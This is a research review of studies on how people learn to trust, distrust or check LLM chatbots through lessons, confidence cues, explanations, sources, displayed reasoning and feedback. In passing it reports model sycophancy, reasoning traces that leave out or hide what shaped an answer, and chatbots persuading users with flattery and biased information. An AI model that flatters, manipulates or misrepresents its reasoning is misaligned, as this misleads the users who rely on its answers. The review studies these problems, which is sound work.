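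Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested two ways of teaching people about asking ChatGPT health questions. They recruited Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the past six months and had no university education, and analysed the answers of 592 of them. One group watched an animation, another saw the same messages as a set of images, and a third saw neither. Participants then rated how likely they would be to use ChatGPT in seven situations, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

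| | Animation | Images | No lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk questions, such as what a blood test measures | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Higher-risk questions, such as what a test result means for the patient | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Trust in ChatGPT, out of 5 | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

After the lesson, participants trusted ChatGPT less, but they changed their plans only for the higher-risk questions. Rather than becoming warier of ChatGPT in general, they now separated the tasks it suits from those it doesn't. Lee and See, writing about automation, call this kind of change an increase in the resolution of trust.

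This is one of the more encouraging results in the field, but Ayre and colleagues measured intentions rather than behaviour. The lesson covered which kinds of question are riskier, so participants may only have repeated what they had just learned, and none of them had to judge an actual answer. Such lessons also go out of date. Ayre and colleagues based theirs on what ChatGPT could do between November 2023 and May 2024, and someone who remembers it today may avoid questions that newer systems answer well.

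*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) proposes evaluating lessons about AI errors more directly, by testing whether users can predict which questions a model will get wrong. Other researchers have often judged such lessons by how accurate the person and the AI are together. That accuracy also depends on how well the person does the task alone, so it can stay low even when the person has learned exactly where the model fails.

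### Playing the part of a model in training

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, turned an explanation of how LLMs learn into a game called LLMimic, which takes about 15 minutes. The player takes the role of a model and goes through three stages of training:

- In pretraining, the player predicts the next word of a text.
- In supervised fine-tuning, the player answers questions by imitating example answers.
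- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the player compares two acceptable answers and tries to pick the one that earns the higher reward.

A score changes after every choice, and a short note explains the idea behind it, such as why models invent facts.

The game also taught players about persuasion. They saw examples of manipulative text and wrote messages about weight loss that appealed to logic or to the speaker's credentials. The last stage showed them how models use emotion and personal details to persuade.

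Fan and colleagues recruited 313 US adults online in December 2025 and kept 274 after excluding those who failed attention checks or exceeded limits on the interaction. They had randomly assigned 141 of these to play the game and 133 to watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, and another tried to get money by any means, without naming a cause. The third helped the participant book a hotel in New York and prioritized hotels labelled "Featured".

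Fan and colleagues counted participants as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose a promoted hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower among people who had played the game (an odds ratio of 0.58, p = .045). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the share of people persuaded fell by less than 42%. In the comparison group, 32.4% of those whose chatbot asked for money without giving a reason agreed to pay. An odds ratio of 0.58 would reduce that share to about 22%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.96, so the true effect could be large or close to nothing. Participants also knew that the payments were simulated, although the researchers asked them to behave as if they were real.

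Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 out of 7 among the players and from 4.91 to 4.54 among those who watched the video. A loss of trust therefore can't explain why the players were harder to persuade. The players also rated their own AI literacy higher, but those ratings did not predict who was persuaded. The difference must come from something the questionnaires didn't measure, and the material on persuasion is an obvious candidate. Because the comparison group watched a history video, the experiment can't separate the effect of understanding how models learn from that of having just practised persuasive techniques.

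The players also became harder to persuade in all three situations, including when the chatbot was raising money for a real charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game seems to build "a general resistance", which could make people turn down good suggestions too.

There are some signs that players became more discerning. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more than non-players to the charity ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43.18 compared with $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the game changed how many refused, so the players and non-players being compared may be different sorts of people.

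Players also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful (6.17 out of 7, compared with 5.31), which Fan and colleagues interpret as a better response to ethical persuasion. But the chatbot may not have deserved the higher rating. When the researchers had an LLM classify its persuasive techniques, the most common was biased information, followed by appeals to scarcity.

### Practice in prompting and checking

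*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* describes a workshop totalling two hours for pupils aged about 13 to 15 in a French school. The pupils first learned how LLMs generate text, why fluent answers can be wrong and what problems to look for. They then practised using an LLM in small groups, each with a goal and a first attempt at a prompt. The groups predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if needed.

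Two days later, the pupils used a chatbot to help them solve six science problems on subjects the workshop had not covered. Other classes took the same test without attending the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested prompt that the pupil could accept or replace. Half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but the pupils did not know this.

Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other classes. They also accepted slightly fewer of the complete prompts (74.4% compared with 79.2%). Their ability to tell complete prompts from incomplete ones (d′) was 0.53, compared with 0.28 in the other classes, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .150). On this measure alone, the workshop may simply have made pupils more inclined to write their own prompts.

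The pupils' next steps are better evidence that they had learned to check. After accepting an incomplete prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. Both groups were rightly more likely to judge an answer correct if it came from a complete prompt, but the difference was larger among workshop pupils, who seem to have become better at telling adequate answers from poor ones. However, the researchers did not collect the conversations, so they had to infer the quality of each answer from its prompt.

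Practice may also have made it less risky for pupils to reject a suggested prompt, because they could write a good replacement. Pupils who had not attended the workshop scored about 4.3 points out of 20 lower when they replaced a complete prompt than when they accepted one, presumably because they dropped information that the chatbot needed. Workshop pupils scored no lower when they wrote their own.

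Overall, the workshop pupils scored 11.38 out of 20 and the others 10.29, a difference small enough for the make-up of the groups to matter. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and had no measure of the pupils' earlier ability in science. Of the 162 pupils who began, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 did not finish all six problems, which left 76 workshop pupils and 40 others. Roughly a quarter of the workshop group missed the test, and if weaker pupils were more likely to be absent, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

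Better prompting may not be enough when the chatbot picks up the user's mistakes. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tried to teach 60 adults to avoid this problem. Participants ranked items by how useful they would be in an imagined survival situation, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final version. They did this for two situations before the lesson and two after it. Everyone watched a short video about AI and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. A randomly chosen 32 then learned five ways to counter it, including leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence. The other 28 got general advice on writing clear prompts.

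After the specific lesson, the assistant was much less likely to put a user's wrong items in the same positions the user had given them (odds ratio 0.26). But it still recommended as many of those wrong items overall, and the final rankings became no more accurate. Some of the drop may be a return to a typical level rather than an effect of the lesson, because on a related measure the assistant's rankings had matched those of the group given the specific lesson more closely from the start.

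### Training for professionals

Longer courses for professionals don't necessarily remove overreliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

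Doctors given the altered recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the planted errors reduced accuracy by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

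Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, studied how people used their training in their own work. They ran an online course for 87 educators in higher education, covering the abilities and limits of AI, prompt writing and the evaluation of answers. As part of the course, the educators built 214 chatbots, many for tutoring students, and 36 reached students or staff. The researchers analysed 17,407 messages from February 2025 to July 2026, including the educators' own tests and later conversations with users.

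The educators mostly tested what they expected cooperative users to do. For each chatbot, the researchers listed the kinds of request users made and checked whether the educator had tried them beforehand. The educators had tried 91% of the ordinary kinds but only 26% of the adversarial ones (6 of 23), such as attempts to get assignment answers or a ghostwritten essay. The educators repeatedly tested and revised only 14% of the chatbots.

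Educators can know about a risk in a chatbot and still not test for it. Some chatbots gave students answers instead of helping them work through the problem. In 92% of these failures, the educator had already written an instruction against giving direct answers, but few educators had tried to make the chatbot break it. Users tried to extract answers from eight of the chatbots, and the educators had tested this on only two.

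Running more tests was not linked to fewer failures among the 36 chatbots in use. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the choice of tests matters more than their number, though 36 chatbots are too few to confirm this. The study also cannot show what the course achieved, because Xiao and colleagues did not test the educators beforehand or compare them with untrained educators.

### Which lessons improved discrimination

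The experiments with a comparison group suggest that practice and specific information about risks do more for discrimination than explanations or warnings.

| Study | Lesson | Comparison group | Result | Delay before testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Text on how ChatGPT works and fails | Shorter general text | General scepticism | None |
| Kıyak and colleagues | One-line warning | No warning | No change, and no measure of discrimination | None |
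| Peters and Scharlau | Instruction to stay cautious | Neutral instructions | Slightly less benefit from right advice | None |
| Ayre and colleagues | Animation or images about risky health questions | No lesson | More selective intentions | None |
| Fan and colleagues | Game about model training and persuasion | Video on AI history | General resistance to persuasion | None |
| *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* | Workshop with practice in prompting and checking | No workshop | Better judgement of answers, but no clear gain in judging prompts | Two days |
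| Koyuturk and colleagues | Ways to counter sycophancy | General prompting advice | Less mirroring by the assistant, but no gain in accuracy | None |

The French workshop provides the only direct sign that a lesson helped people tell good answers from bad ones, and it was not a randomised experiment. It also lasted two hours, while the Estonian pupils read for about four minutes, so it may have worked better because of its length rather than because it included practice. The choice of test may also explain the difference, because the French pupils had practised much the same steps that the researchers later counted, whereas the Estonian pupils had read about reasoning errors but had not practised finding them in a maths solution. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give randomly assigned groups equally long lessons, one with practice and one without, and test both on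 the same task.

Very little is known about how long these effects last. The longest delay in the table is two days. The educators' chatbots produced 18 months of records, but those show how people used the chatbots, not how much the educators remembered. Using a chatbot could also quickly weaken a lesson's effect, as may have happened with the companion video in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The French researchers tested the pupils near the end of the school year and did not test them again, so their study can't show whether the pupils still asked follow-up questions after the summer.

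## Confidence scores, explanations and sources shown with an answer

Lessons come before use and cover AI in general or a broad kind of task. A product can also inform people as they decide, by showing a confidence score, an explanation, links to sources, a warning or the model's written reasoning beside each answer. Researchers call these signals cues. A cue can differ from one answer to the next, so it could help the shop owner from the second section decide whether a particular answer about delivery fees needs checking, although she can misread it.

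### Confidence scores

A confidence score is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers marked 80% are right. If a wrong answer costs a shop owner $400 and checking an answer costs her $25, checking saves her money on average when the chance of an error is above 25/400, or 6.25%. With calibrated scores, she should check any answer marked below about 94% and accept the rest.

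An overconfident system would lead her to skip checks she needs, as her own guess of 95% did. If the system is underconfident and marks answers 80% when 98% of them are right, she will spend $25 each time to avoid an expected loss of $8. A system that is right 80% of the time and marks every answer 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help her choose which answers to check.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how people respond when an AI's stated confidence does or doesn't match whether its advice is right. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label was appropriate, with high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice. On seven it was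 misleading, and on the other five it was medium.

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers when the label was right, but by only 2 points when it was misleading.

Fregosi and colleagues measured overreliance with an odds-based index, where 1 means people give up a right answer for wrong advice as often as they keep it. The index was 0.46 when the wrong advice came with high confidence and 0.14 when it came with low confidence. Underconfidence seems to have been more harmful than overconfidence. A similar index for underreliance was 0.53 when right advice came with high confidence and 5.96 when it came with low confidence. So when the AI gave the right answer with low confidence, most people who had started with a wrong answer still ended with one.

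The experiment shows that people follow confidence labels, but not how much a product with well-calibrated labels would help them. Every participant saw accurate labels on eight puzzles and misleading ones on seven, so nobody used a system with reliable labels or one without labels. Everyone also got the same advice on the same puzzles, and the advice on the eight with accurate labels may have been easier to correct than the advice on the other seven.

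Participants rated advice as more useful when it came with high confidence (2.48 out of 4) than with low confidence (1.87). Whether the stated confidence was warranted made much less difference (2.21 compared with 2.09). A company that designs its product around user ratings may therefore have a reason to make it sound confident.

### Explanations

Users can judge whether an answer is right from its explanation if wrong answers come with worse reasons, but an LLM can write fluent reasons for both right and wrong answers. To prepare the experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It produced a plausible paragraph each time.

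In one study, 308 participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Some of its responses included an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

| Shown with the answer | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
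| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Some of the d′ values, calculated here from the published percentages, are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. The figures also include people who would have given the same answer without the chatbot.

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. When the answer was wrong, explanations also reduced the share of participants who said they would probably ask a follow-up question, from 65% with no explanation or sources to 28%.

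Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. For example, a chatbot was asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. It wrongly answered yes, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. A reader could catch the error by noticing that 213 is about half of 430, instead of having to look up both figures.

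Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. Participants agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Three questions are too few to be sure that the contradictions caused the difference. But none of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so a contradiction was a useful warning here, unlike in Chen and colleagues' experiment with the three videos.

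### Sources and evidence

A link suggests that someone other than the chatbot supports the answer. Users can open the link to check this, or take its presence as a sign of quality. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, so people became better at telling them apart.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for people who had none. People who open links may be more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole gap. The links also led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, which users can't count on. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites an experiment in which citations increased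 trust even when they gave the answer little support.

People read far more of the evidence when it is on the same page as the answer. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate the energy it took to build. For each claim, they could open two documents without leaving the page before choosing whether to use the verdict or do more research. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

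Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.99. This is well above the 0.43 in Berger and colleagues' pooled data, but participants here could reject a verdict by asking for more research, which is easier than committing to a different answer. The evidence probably helped, but how much is unknown because every participant had access to it.

Warren and colleagues also varied the explanations. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw what had made the system more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict restated with its certainty score. The explanations made no measurable difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts, and d′ was about 1.0 in all three groups. But the explanations did reduce how much people read. The group without a real explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 57% and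 55% in the other two groups.

This experiment is also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by Jingyi Sun. The thesis separates an explanation's plausibility (whether it makes sense to people) from its faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its output) and its utility (whether it helps people achieve their goal). Participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than the restatement, so they found the explanations plausible. But the explanations had no detectable utility beyond that of the documents for telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

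People still followed weaker cues when they had evidence. Participants used 62.6% of the verdicts that came with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty, even though the researchers had chosen claims for which certainty was unrelated to correctness. Some also found documents more credible when they contained statistics, even though they didn't know who had written them.

Showing evidence in more detail may change users' attitudes without changing their behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches individual claims in an LLM's answer to evidence in research papers. Its 26 participants trusted the LLM less than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change measurably. A study this small could have missed a moderate change in reliance.

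### Disclaimers and highlighting

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful with advice from GPT-4o, now an old model. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone and then again with advice. A control group saw the advice unchanged, and each of the other groups saw one alteration:

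- a disclaimer after every answer, reminding the user to verify it
- red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability
- advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so that the user had to work it out.

On the law school questions, the control group switched to right advice 66% of the time and resisted wrong advice 44% of the time. Highlighting raised resistance to wrong advice to 62% but seems to have lowered switching to right advice to 52%, so it mostly made people more sceptical of advice in general. Hiding the answer had a similar effect, with resistance to wrong advice at 63% and switching to right advice at 58%. Only the disclaimer improved both, raising switching to right advice to 71% and resistance to wrong advice to 56%. This raised d′, a measure of how well people distinguished right advice from wrong, from about 0.26 to 0.70.

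The disclaimer's success is hard to explain, because the same sentence followed every answer and couldn't show which ones were wrong. It may have made people think harder about the question, or the result may have been luck. The improvement only just reached statistical significance (p = .04), and Bo and colleagues found none on the jars. In the later experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no measurable effect on medical students. Bo and colleagues expected that people might learn to ignore a permanent warning.

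Highlighting varies from answer to answer. The colour shows how uncertain the model's prediction of the next word was, but a user will probably assume that a red word is likely to be false. A model may give similar probabilities to "big" and "large", where either word would do, and a high probability to a wrong date. Participants who saw highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did. On the law school questions, their confidence also rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

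### Displayed reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and products show users these steps or a summary. The steps may be an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer, though it is natural to read them as a full one. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites evidence that models often leave out factors they used and sometimes settle on an answer before writing much of the reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three open models by inserting hints into their reasoning. The altered reasoning affected the output, but the models did not disclose this.

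Incomplete reasoning could still help a reader spot a wrong answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this with science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow the text but would struggle to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The five groups had 25 people each. The last column of the table is again calculated from the published percentages.

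| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing reasoning with an answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. It therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as showing arguments for and against did. This is more favourable to reasoning than the paper's conclusion that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell the difference. The two-sided arguments mainly made people more cautious, which is an advantage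 if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. However, each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

Participants seem to have used the clarity of the reasoning to judge whether an answer was right. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Clear reasoning was therefore only weak evidence that an answer was right, although confusing reasoning was a reasonable sign that it was wrong.

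Readers also miss some flaws more often than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral situation, with a picture, and asked whether it contained an error. People reported an error in 69.0% of cases where the researchers had planted a contradiction, 66.3% where they had planted an invented detail, and only 39.4% where a necessary step was missing. They also reported one in 15.5% of cases where the reasoning was sound. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in models' reasoning when the researchers planted no errors.

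Park and colleagues found that confident phrases such as "without doubt" in an AI's reasoning lowered the odds that people would report an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone, but did not change their trust ratings. The researchers asked participants directly about errors, so people who read an AI's reasoning for their own purposes may notice even fewer.

Errors can be harder to find in reasoning that is laid out more neatly. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for presenting reasoning, with 50 participants. People preferred reasoning arranged as a plan or a series of smaller problems, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. With the formats they preferred, they also flagged sound reasoning as wrong more often, and they showed high trust but little willingness to verify.

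*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned a model's long reasoning into a tree that users could edit. The 16 participants reported more control and a better grasp of the model's assumptions, but these reports don't show that they caught more errors. The tree may well suit the personal decisions it was designed for.

### When a cue is worth using

A cue helps users judge an answer only if it varies with correctness and takes less effort to use than doing the task without it. Suppose the shop owner asks 100 tax questions and the chatbot gets 20 wrong. Looking up every rule would cost her 100 × $25, or $2,500. Now suppose the product flags 16 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. If she checks only those 26, she spends $650 and loses 4 × $400, or $1,600, on the errors she misses, for a total of $2,250.

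The flag saves her $250, or $2.50 per answer. She values half an hour at $25, so $2.50 is worth three minutes of her time. If she needs longer than that to interpret the flag on each answer, she would be better off ignoring it and looking up every rule. If the flag appeared on 64 of the 80 right answers as well as 16 of the 20 wrong ones, it would be worth nothing, because one in five answers would be wrong whether flagged or not.

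The time it takes to read an explanation matters most when the task itself is quick. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Without AI, they took about 7 seconds per example and were right about 70% of the time. Seeing an AI verdict that was right 80% of the time didn't slow them down, but adding a written explanation raised the time to 10 to 12 seconds.

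The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. They made people less likely to reject the AI's correct verdicts but more likely to follow its wrong ones. When the verdict was wrong, the trained tutors made the wrong decision 75.0% of the time with an explanation and 66.0% without one. Highlighting the phrases the AI classified as good praise did not increase overreliance, but it took about as long to use and did not improve accuracy.

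An explanation that takes five minutes to read could still be worth reading if the alternative is an afternoon of research. But people who can't easily check an answer also can't easily tell whether the cue shown with it is reliable. The shop owner can count how often flagged answers turn out to be wrong only if she learns the right answers from somewhere else.

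## How trust changes with repeated use and feedback

The shop owner who overestimates how well her chatbot answers tax questions could correct her mistake by using it, as long as she finds out which answers were wrong. Each time she sees how its advice turned out, she revises her expectation before the next question. After enough questions, her trust should match how often the chatbot has been right.

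One standard way to work out how far she should revise is to treat her starting belief as if it came from earlier cases. Suppose the belief is worth S cases, in which the chatbot was right a proportion p of the time. After c more right answers and f more wrong ones, her new estimate should be

(S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

She began at 95%. If she gives that belief the weight of ten cases, one right answer raises her estimate to 95.5% and one wrong answer lowers it to 9.5/11, or 86%. At 86%, the expected loss from an unchecked answer is about $55, more than the $25 it costs her to check, so discovering one mistake would make her start checking. But she discovers mistakes mainly by checking, and she doesn't check while she expects 95% accuracy, so c and f stay at zero and her estimate doesn't change.

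### Learning when every outcome is visible

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people nearly ideal conditions for learning. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots, with a confidence score. They decided whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the scores meant.

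Participants in one group, who used an overconfident AI, correctly judged whether its answers were right 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. By then they accepted 92% of its right answers and 19% of its wrong ones, a d′ of about 2.3, which is far higher than in the experiments on explanations and sources. However, the AI's confidence scores were unusually informative, and someone who used them perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. In another group, the AI was more confident when it was wrong, and 44% of participants never learned to use its scores.

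Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a rule that psychologists first developed for conditioning. In this rule, people revise their trust in proportion to their surprise, which is the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the probability they gave to a right answer. For someone who expects 95% accuracy, a right answer is a surprise of 0.05 and a wrong one a surprise of −0.95. Trust that starts high can therefore fall quickly but has little room to rise. The rule also implies that a confident mistake lowers trust more than a hesitant one, because the user expected the confident answer to be right.

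People seem to learn more slowly on everyday tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people received simulated AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each of 30 trials, they learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future. Their ratings moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula above implies. They also carried their ratings over to new tasks, as the shop owner did when she judged the AI's tax answers by its help with her letters. A rating 10 points higher at the end of one kind of task predicted a rating 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, although the AI's accuracy differed between them.

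The same researchers reanalysed these data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) and found that 67.3% of the ratings did not change after feedback. Ratings were more likely to change when the outcome was surprising. Some beliefs may have changed even when the ratings didn't, because people round their answers or don't bother to move a slider by two points. But participants whose ratings never changed ended with ratings about 30 points away from the AI's real accuracy, compared with 21 points for the others, even though their feedback had been just as surprising.

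### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people consult an LLM repeatedly, with or without learning whether its advice was right. Participants first answered 30 hard two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and answered those again.

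In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer, so the share of participants who switched shows how far they relied on it by then. The four experiments varied this procedure:

- Experiment 1 told 123 students the correct answer after each conversation.
- Experiment 2 gave 128 students no feedback.
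- Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to talk to the LLM or just read a one-line hint with its answer. The last question was the one each student had answered most confidently and correctly, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer.
- Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The 263 people who received advice all got feedback.

The table gives the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in the last round.

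| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
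| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, participants relied much more on an LLM that had been right than on one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the LLM's record made no detectable difference to how much they relied on it, and the gap between 48% and 38% in experiment 3 could easily be due to chance.

Participants without feedback noticed some of the errors. In experiment 2, they rated the adviser that was always right as making fewer mistakes than the one that was always wrong. During the first four conversations of experiment 3, they gave in to 48% of the LLM's false arguments, compared with 81% of its true ones. But they didn't rely on the bad adviser any less afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

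The 67% in experiment 3 also measures overreliance, because all of those participants gave up a right answer for a wrong one. It was reasonable to follow an adviser that had been right four times out of four, but participants had learned from feedback which adviser to trust, not how to judge its argument. In experiment 1, advisers persuaded 76% of participants when arguing for the right answer and 82% when arguing for the wrong one. Participants answered 51% of the last questions correctly before the conversation and 47% after it.

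Reliance was high from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected trust to grow as a good adviser proved itself. In experiment 4, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation. After four right answers it persuaded 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. The 83% is slightly inflated because GPT-5 was mostly arguing for right answers at that stage. A fairer comparison, which the researchers made after seeing the data, showed a rise from 74% to 90%, so a good record may increase reliance somewhat.

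Across all five conversations in experiment 4, participants finally chose GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include people who agreed with the adviser from the start. In the last round, participants were somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong when it came from a person, though this difference could be due to chance. Human advisers persuaded 65% when they were right and 33% when they were wrong (a d′ of about 0.83), compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5 (0.44). The human advisers were other participants who had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned and often knew little about the subject, so the comparison doesn't show that people trust a chatbot more than an expert.

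Jones and colleagues had an LLM label the techniques used in all 3,563 conversations. The odds that an LLM adviser persuaded a participant were about 2.5 times as high when its first message flattered them, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. The study did not assign flattery at random, so this is weaker evidence than the sycophancy experiments in a later section. Participants who said they knew more about the subject were no harder to persuade, but those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

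These results come from five short conversations in one sitting, with no payment for right answers. The researchers instructed the LLMs to argue for a side, whereas an ordinary chatbot makes mistakes without such instructions and is seldom wrong four times in a row. The questions were also hard and had only two options, so participants had few ways to spot a bad answer. Outside the laboratory, people usually get some feedback, but not an authoritative verdict on every answer.

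### After an error

Older research suggested that one visible mistake could do lasting damage to trust. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people abandoned simple algorithms after minor mistakes and judged them more harshly than human advisers, a pattern called algorithm aversion. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), feedback raised trust over time, but trust dropped after a case where following the AI made someone's answer worse.

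*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured how long such a drop lasts. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. They decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision and then learned whether the answer was right. After the tenth question, some participants saw five confidently wrong answers in a row. They bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents among people whose AI gave sensible scores throughout.

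In a follow-up that varied the number of confident errors, a single error had no clear effect. People who had seen five still bet less over the last 20 questions than people who had seen none (5.3 cents compared with 6.8). By then, however, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones had almost recovered. They judged 90% of the answers correctly, compared with 92% for people who had seen no confident errors.

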